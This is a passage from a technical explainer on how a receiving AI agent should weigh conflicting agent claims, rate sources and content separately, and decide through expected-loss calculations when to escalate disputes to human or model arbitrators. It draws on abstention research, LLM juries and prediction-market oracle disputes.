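The textbooks overlapped too little to test corroboration in the same experiment, so Raja ran separate tests. Between English Wikipedia and its simplified edition, the rule upgraded all 603 pairs of matching statements evaluated. It correctly made no upgrade in eight cases designed to fail, such as two chains that shared a family of models. Between two physics textbooks by different authors, it upgraded all 104 pairs, but Raja ran no cases designed to fail. These results show that the rule upgrades claims when it should, but not that upgraded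 claims are more often true. The upgrades also corrected weak grades that Raja had assigned to good sources.

### Rating the source and the content separately

Intelligence services have rated source and content separately since the Second World War, when the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty code, which NATO still uses. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its content.

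| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The code can express distinctions that a single score hides. If the trial restore failed, agent A's claim that the backup was sound might be B5, an improbable report from a usually reliable source. Its claim about the phone call might be B6, which means the source is usually reliable but nobody can judge the content. Unlike Raja's framework, the code does not cover the chain between the source and the reader.

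Analysts seldom assign mixed ratings such as B5. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite a 1968 study in which most ratings paired matching ranks, such as A1, B2 or C3, and later work suggesting that raters use the source's reliability to judge the content's credibility. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources send more true reports. But if an analyst writes "2" only because the source is a B, the number adds no information, and a reader who treats the letter and number as separate evidence will count the source's record twice.

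Readers have trouble with the codes as well. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains compared pairs of reports and also assigned a probability to each code. In about a third of cases, their comparisons and probabilities contradicted each other or failed to agree clearly.

*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found that analysts who judged the same code twice were less consistent when its letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. Kelly and colleagues tried to confirm this with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 non-analysts. Using a different measure of error, they found that judgments were most consistent when the letter and number differed moderately, as in A3. Reanalysing the 2023 data with the new measure gave the same pattern, so the earlier finding may have come from its scoring method. A comparison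 designed to avoid this problem gave mixed results, and the question remains open.

In the new experiments, both ratings raised every judgment the participants made, and for most questions neither clearly counted for more. But when asked how trustworthy the information itself was, analysts favoured the code with the better source in all three comparisons. When asked how likely the information was to be accurate, they rated E1 above A5, and the other two comparisons showed no difference. A designer who wants an agent to judge content should therefore probably ask whether a claim is accurate, not whether the agent trusts it. However, the participants were people who saw only the codes, without any reports, so the experiments can't show whether separate ratings lead to more accurate conclusions.

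Software can keep the letter and the number separate, which analysts failed to do even when instructed to. If a program already hides the senders' names from the model, it can assign the letter and leave the number to the model. For the phone call, the model would have nothing to compare the claim with and should answer 6. The letter would still reflect A's good record, so the receiver could use that record to decide how far to discount the claim without mistaking it for evidence about what the customer said.

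## When a dispute should go to arbitration, and how arbitration works

The receiver's only evidence about consent is A's good track record. It can delete the records, keep them, or ask an arbitrator. The best choice depends on how likely consent is, how much harm each mistake would do, and how often the arbitrator is wrong.

### The escalation rule

The calculation goes back to machines that read printed characters. If a smudged character could be a 3 or an 8, the machine can guess and risk an error, or set the character aside for a person to read. Chow (1957) assigned a loss to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rejection rule and how a machine's error rate relates to its rejection rate. Researchers call declining to answer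 *abstention*, or the reject option.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that when rejecting carries a fixed loss, a classifier calculates the expected loss of its best answer and rejects if that exceeds the fixed loss. For the receiver of a claim, let p be the probability that the claim is true, L₁ the loss from acting on a false claim, and L₂ the loss from holding back on a true one. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)L₁, and holding back has an expected loss of pL₂.

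A fixed cost would be enough if the arbitrator were always right. If it charges C and gives the wrong answer with probability e, its mistakes cost L₁ when the claim is false and L₂ when it is true. The receiver should therefore escalate when

min((1 − p)L₁, pL₂) > C + e((1 − p)L₁ + pL₂)

Suppose deleting the records without consent would cost the company $1,000, and keeping them unnecessarily would cost $10. The arbitrator charges $2 and is wrong 5% of the time.

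| Odds that the customer consented | Delete | Keep | Ask the arbitrator | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | $250.0 | $7.5 | $14.9 | Keep |
| 8:1 | $111.1 | $8.9 | $8.0 | Ask |
| 100:1 | $9.9 | $9.9 | $3.0 | Ask |
| 106:1 | $9.3 | $9.9 | $3.0 | Ask |
| 500:1 | $2.0 | $10.0 | $2.6 | Delete |

After hearing from A and B, the receiver's odds are 8:1, so it should request arbitration, though this saves less than a dollar. If the fee were $3, it would do better to keep the records without arbitration. Arbitration saves the most, about $7, when deleting and keeping the records have the same expected loss. This happens at p = L₁/(L₁ + L₂), which is 0.99 here, or odds of 100:1.

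Arbitration is the cheapest choice when the receiver's odds that the customer consented are between about 7:1 and 379:1. Outside that range, a ruling either couldn't change the receiver's decision or would do so too rarely to justify the fee. If an arbitrator is wrong 5% of the time, its ruling has a likelihood ratio of 19:1. A ruling that the customer consented would therefore raise odds of 8:1 to 152:1, which is high enough to justify deleting the records. It would raise odds of 3:1 only to 57:1, and keeping the records would still be better.

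Under Liu's rule, high-stakes claims that nobody can verify go to arbitration regardless of the agents' reputations. The formula supports this only when not acting is also expensive. If a wrong deletion cost $10,000, asking the arbitrator at odds of 8:1 would cost $58, because the arbitrator's mistakes would be so expensive. Keeping the records would still cost $8.90, so the receiver should keep them without asking. But if the law required deletion by tonight and keeping the records also cost $1,000, a ruling could be worth up to $450.

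An arbitrator also gives some protection against an inflated reputation. In the earlier example, 20 unchecked verdicts in A's favour raised the odds from 8:1 to 106:1. With no arbitrator, the receiver would delete the records at 106:1, expecting to lose $9.3, when the expected loss at the correct odds is $111. With an arbitrator, the receiver asks for a ruling at either odds. This protection lasts only until 58 unchecked verdicts have pushed the odds past 379:1, when the receiver stops asking.

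### Whether models know when to abstain

The rule needs a trustworthy value of p. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. In *ambiguity rejection*, the available information doesn't settle the answer, as with the unrecorded call. In *novelty rejection*, the case is too different from the cases the system has learned from. If A and B disagreed about a contract clause and neither had made a checked claim about contracts, the receiver could still calculate odds from their scores on backups, but those odds would mean little.

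Hendrickx and colleagues describe a filter that checks for unfamiliar cases before they reach the main model. It works with any model and can save the computation needed to run it. However, the filter can't use the model's confidence in its output, so it is usually suitable only for detecting unfamiliar cases. A receiver could use a simple program as the filter, sending a dispute to arbitration whenever the agents have too few checked claims on the subject.

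Language models differ widely in how readily they escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film recommendations. Each case came with the accuracy rate of a simple statistical rule on such cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so by this estimate they would usually escalate even an answer that was certain to be correct. These figures are approximate because they come from straight lines fitted to uneven data. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition that the researchers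 examined.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the penalty for escalating, a model should act when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the correct choice 62.0% of the time. Telling it the penalties raised this only to 63.9%, but adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. Telling GPT-5-mini the penalties and allowing it more reasoning raised its figure from 64.7% to 87.1%.

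DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got the best results by training Qwen to copy the stated accuracy into the cost formula. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision it hadn't been trained on. When no accuracy was stated, it generated its own figure and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. Since the rule is simple arithmetic, a designer could have an ordinary program apply it, and the hard part would be estimating p.

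Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one partway through an answer. When both kinds of mistake carry the same loss L, the rule simplifies to asking for help whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds C/L + e. Shaikh derives the same threshold for a model deciding whether to hand over finished work. He also proves that the extra loss from a poor policy has a limit, which depends on how far the model's stated probabilities are from the true ones. He therefore considers accurate probabilities more important than a cleverer rule, and "confidently wrong" predictions the main danger. His first test on real models, in which a small coding model could hand over to a larger one, confirmed two of three predictions.

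### People, panels and model judges

The simplest arbitrators are the people who own the agents. In Liu's protocol, a dispute goes to the owners when two agents judge a commitment differently, or when one side proposes a change and the other neither signs nor disputes it within an agreed time. The time limit prevents either side from blocking a decision by staying silent. The owners can use the side-by-side report of where the two logs differ, or settle the matter by phone, which Liu considers a normal part of the protocol.

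This is arbitration in the full sense only when both agents have the same owner, whose decision binds them. When the owners differ, Liu deliberately provides no higher authority, so the dispute may end with the disagreement recorded but unresolved. If the company's agent says the customer consented and the customer's agent denies it, the two sides need an outside arbitrator whose decision they agreed in advance to accept.

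A panel of agents could be more accurate than a single arbitrator. If three arbitrators each err 5% of the time, and do so independently, their majority errs only 0.7% of the time. At 8:1, the expected cost of asking all three is about $6.90, including all three fees, compared with $8 for asking one. But if the three always made the same mistakes, asking them would cost $12, so the receiver should keep the records instead.

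The fact-checking jury in *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to make jurors independent. Its four members are language-model judges with different instructions. One looks for causal mistakes, for example, while another prefers evidence from government institutions, major news outlets and academic organisations. All four read the same evidence, so a document missing from the search would mislead all of them. The judge that prefers established institutions also brings the sources' reputations back into the decision.

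Each judge's vote counts in proportion to its trust score multiplied by its confidence, where

trust = 0.4 × average search score + 0.4 × confidence + 0.2 if it finished without an error

The judges share the evidence, so the search score should be the same for all of them, and the relative weight of any judge that finishes properly depends only on its stated confidence. With a search score of 0.5, one judge that is 90% confident outvotes two that are 50% confident, by 0.68 to 0.60. The formula doesn't include how often each judge has been right. Gaddam and colleagues also report that frequent abstentions limited the jury's performance, and that conventional trained classifiers did better on their benchmark.

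A different approach uses one model as judge and lets people pay to challenge it. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose this for betting on questions with no outside answer, such as which language model is better at a task. Traders submit evidence, and the evidence decides the result. The procedure for admitting it has four steps:

1. A model judge provisionally accepts or rejects the evidence and gives its reasons.
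2. For a limited time, anyone can offer a stake, which is money they will lose if their challenge fails. An auction gives the right to challenge to the highest bidder.
3. The challenger writes a counter-argument, and the judge decides again with the whole history in front of it.
4. If the judge changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the platform keeps the stake.

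Hossain and colleagues argue that only traders with good reason to think the judge was wrong will expect to profit from a challenge. For a challenger with no other interest in the case, a stake of $100 and a reward of $10 make a challenge worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 91%. But if a successful challenge would also win them $1,000 on a bet, a 9% chance is enough. Raising the stake to about $10,000 would restore the 91% threshold but would also exclude honest challengers who can't afford it.

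The challenger profits by persuading the judge, whether or not the judge was wrong. Hossain and colleagues rejected peer prediction for this job because the people checking evidence might also have bets on the result, but a challenger can have the same conflict of interest. They recognise that stakes need upper and lower limits so that wealthy traders can't dominate, and that the judge remains a central point of failure. They propose the procedure but don't report testing it.

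### Votes weighted by tokens

Polymarket, a site where people bet on yes-or-no questions about events, already uses stakes and relies on a service called UMA to settle disputed bets. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. Challengers dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. Disputes that persist go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens, which takes 48 to 96 hours. Holders submit sealed votes and reveal them later, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some tokens.

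Kleros, another blockchain service, draws small juries at random instead of asking every token holder to vote. A person's chance of selection still rises with the number of tokens they commit, and jurors who vote against the majority can lose some of the tokens they committed.

In March 2025, UMA's voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to Donald Trump's proposed mineral deal, though the two governments hadn't yet signed a deal. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* describes a questionable settlement that month in which one participant used 25% of the voting power on a $7 million contract. Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack, according to a news report that *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) cites.

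A quarter of the votes normally can't decide a dispute alone, so the penalty for disagreeing with the majority probably matters too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of markets like Polymarket, explains that voters do best by predicting how others will vote. That usually leads them to the truth, because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on. But if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early, the others may be afraid to vote against it. Sealed votes don't prevent this if people reveal their positions some other way, and UMA's voters debate disputes openly on the chat service Discord.

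UMA's penalties make its token weights resemble the self-confirming scores described earlier, because a holder who votes with the majority gains influence relative to one who doesn't, regardless of who was right. The weights aren't reputations based on independent checks. At the time of the *SoK* survey, the five largest holders controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a dispute together.

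Many voters also have money on the site. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* carries a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts over the previous year. At least one voter had a bet on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five. This doesn't show that those voters changed the results. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money.

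In 2026, a dispute over the software company Strategy showed how a prominent party can influence the question being decided. Traders had bet more than $60 million on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that the contract referred to when the sale happened and didn't mention when it was announced. During the final review, Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. According to Crypto Valley Journal, the price of a "yes" bet fell below one cent after the dispute escalated, so traders were almost certain that the voters would say no, although the company's own filing put the sale before the deadline.

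The basic facts of the sale weren't in doubt, but the parties disagreed about what the question meant. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran satisfied a contract that required "permanent" peace. More evidence can't settle a question of meaning, and an error rate measured on factual disputes doesn't apply to it. If the customer said "close my account" and A took that as consent to deletion, the receiver needs whoever made the company's rule to explain what counts as consent. Ideally, the company would write that definition down before any dispute arises.

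Established participants may also decide cases that never reach a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) describes a newer version of UMA's system that can allow only participants on an approved list to propose answers. UMA's documentation describes eligibility criteria for its standard list, but according to Polymarket's public page, anyone may propose. Where the restriction applies, every answer that stands unchallenged comes from an approved proposer.

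### Arbitrators with no new evidence

An arbitrator improves the decision only if it has information the receiver lacks or judges the evidence better. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows more generally that one model should pass a case to another only if the expected reduction in errors exceeds the cost of the second model, so a second model that is no more accurate on the case is never worth using.

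Suppose the arbitrator of the consent question sees only A's and B's reports and their track records. It can do no better than the same odds of 8:1. If it rules for the more probable answer, it will approve every deletion in cases like this, and one in nine will lack consent. The expected cost is $113, including the fee. If it takes the losses into account, it will keep the records, which costs $10.9 with the fee. The receiver could have kept them without arbitration for $8.9.

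In this situation, e can't be 5%, because the lowest error rate available from the two reports is 11%, and all of those errors are wrongful deletions. A designer who puts a general accuracy figure into the formula will therefore overestimate what the arbitrator can do. Before escalating, the receiver should ask what the arbitrator can find out. An account manager who knows the customer might be able to reach them on a private number, but a second language model with the same two messages can't.

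Giving arbitrators more evidence can also change which one is best. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds up each expert's fee, the price of any extra information and the expected loss once the expert has it. An expert who does worse without the information can become the best choice if the information helps that expert enough. For example, an account manager who needs ten minutes and access to the customer file may be better than a faster arbitrator who rules from the reports alone.

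If the receiver has already included the agents' reputations in p, letting the arbitrator see them would count them twice. A designer can prevent this by giving the arbitrator the accounts without names or scores. A ruling should go into the agents' records only when it rests on evidence that neither agent supplied.

### Who has to prove the claim

If the arbitrator finds nothing decisive either, the burden of proof determines who loses. Since a wrongful deletion does 100 times as much harm as keeping the records unnecessarily, the burden should fall on A, who says the customer consented. If A can't prove consent, the system keeps the records.

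The losses also determine how strong the proof must be. Deletion makes sense only if the probability of consent is above L₁/(L₁ + L₂), or 99%. An arbitrator who approves whatever seems more likely than not is using a standard of 50%, which is appropriate only when both mistakes cost the same. A stricter arbitrator will approve fewer false claims and reject more true ones. Suppose this one approves 1% of false claims and rejects 20% of true ones. At 8:1, the expected cost of asking it is

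$2 + 0.01 × $111.1 + 0.20 × $8.9 = $4.9

compared with $8.0 for an arbitrator that errs 5% of the time in both directions. The stricter one makes more mistakes overall, about 18% at these odds, but most of them are cheap.

Putting the burden of proof on A also gives agents a reason to keep good records. A could have asked the customer to confirm the call in a short message, while B has no practical way to prove that a customer never agreed to something. Liu's countersignature rule also encourages good records when agents change what one side owes the other. For a routine notice, the sender's signed entry and the receiver's signed receipt are enough proof.

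UMA puts the burden on the challenger, because a proposed answer becomes final if nobody objects in time. This saves effort when most proposals are right and many people have a reason to check them. The same rule would be dangerous for deletions, since a customer who didn't know about the proposal would lose the records by not replying.

A burden of proof can also encourage obstruction if B can block any deletion by saying no and risks nothing by doing so. Requiring a small stake would discourage this, as would auditing a random sample of B's objections and adding the results to its record. Neither measure should be so severe that it deters an agent with a short record from raising a genuine objection.

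### While the dispute is open

Until there is a ruling, the receiver should move the records to locked storage so that either ruling can still be carried out. It should also decide in advance what to do if no ruling arrives. Here the records should stay in storage, because the company can delete them later but can't recover them once they are gone.

Waiting makes arbitration more expensive. If each day costs the company $0.50, a ruling that takes four days raises C from $2 to $4 and the total at 8:1 from $8 to $10. The receiver would then do better to keep the records without asking. More evidence, such as a reply from the customer, may arrive while the receiver waits, and it should withdraw the question if the answer becomes clear.

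A reversible action can make arbitration unnecessary. Suppose the company hides the records from its staff, tells the customer, and permanently deletes them only after 30 days without an objection. If the notice catches enough mistakes to reduce the expected loss per wrongful deletion from $1,000 to $20, going ahead at 8:1 odds costs $2.2, compared with $2.6 for asking and $8.9 for keeping the records. But the loss is still $1,000 if the notice doesn't reach the customer, for example because it went to an old address.

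### When the arbitrator is overloaded

As DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out, an agent that escalates everything saves people no work. It may also make their rulings worse, because a reviewer with a long queue has less time for each case. At 8:1, arbitration is worthwhile only up to an error rate of 5.7%, but at 100:1, where deleting and keeping are equally good, it is worthwhile even at an error rate just under 40%. An overloaded arbitrator should therefore take the cases near 100:1 first, and the receiver can keep the records in the others.

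The fee in the formula should include the reviewer's time. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of human review as total review time multiplied by the hourly rate. If each dispute takes ten minutes and the reviewer earns $30 an hour, C is $5, and the receiver should no longer escalate at 8:1.

A tired reviewer may start approving every claim from A, the more established agent, whether or not it is true. At 8:1 odds that A is right, about 89% of these rulings will be correct, but the company will still lose an average of $113 per dispute, including the fee. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, so a designer should separately measure how often the reviewer approves false claims.

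*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* suggests using language models between automatic acceptance and human arbitration, so that people see only the ambiguous cases. People would then have fewer cases to review, but those cases would be harder than average, and a reviewer who errs on 5% of ordinary disputes may err on many more of them.

Measuring e for unverifiable claims is difficult because the receiver can't check the rulings when they are made. It can follow up on a random sample later, for example by contacting the customers the next week. The customers it reaches may differ from those it doesn't, so the error rate will be only an estimate, but it will be based on evidence from outside the arbitration.
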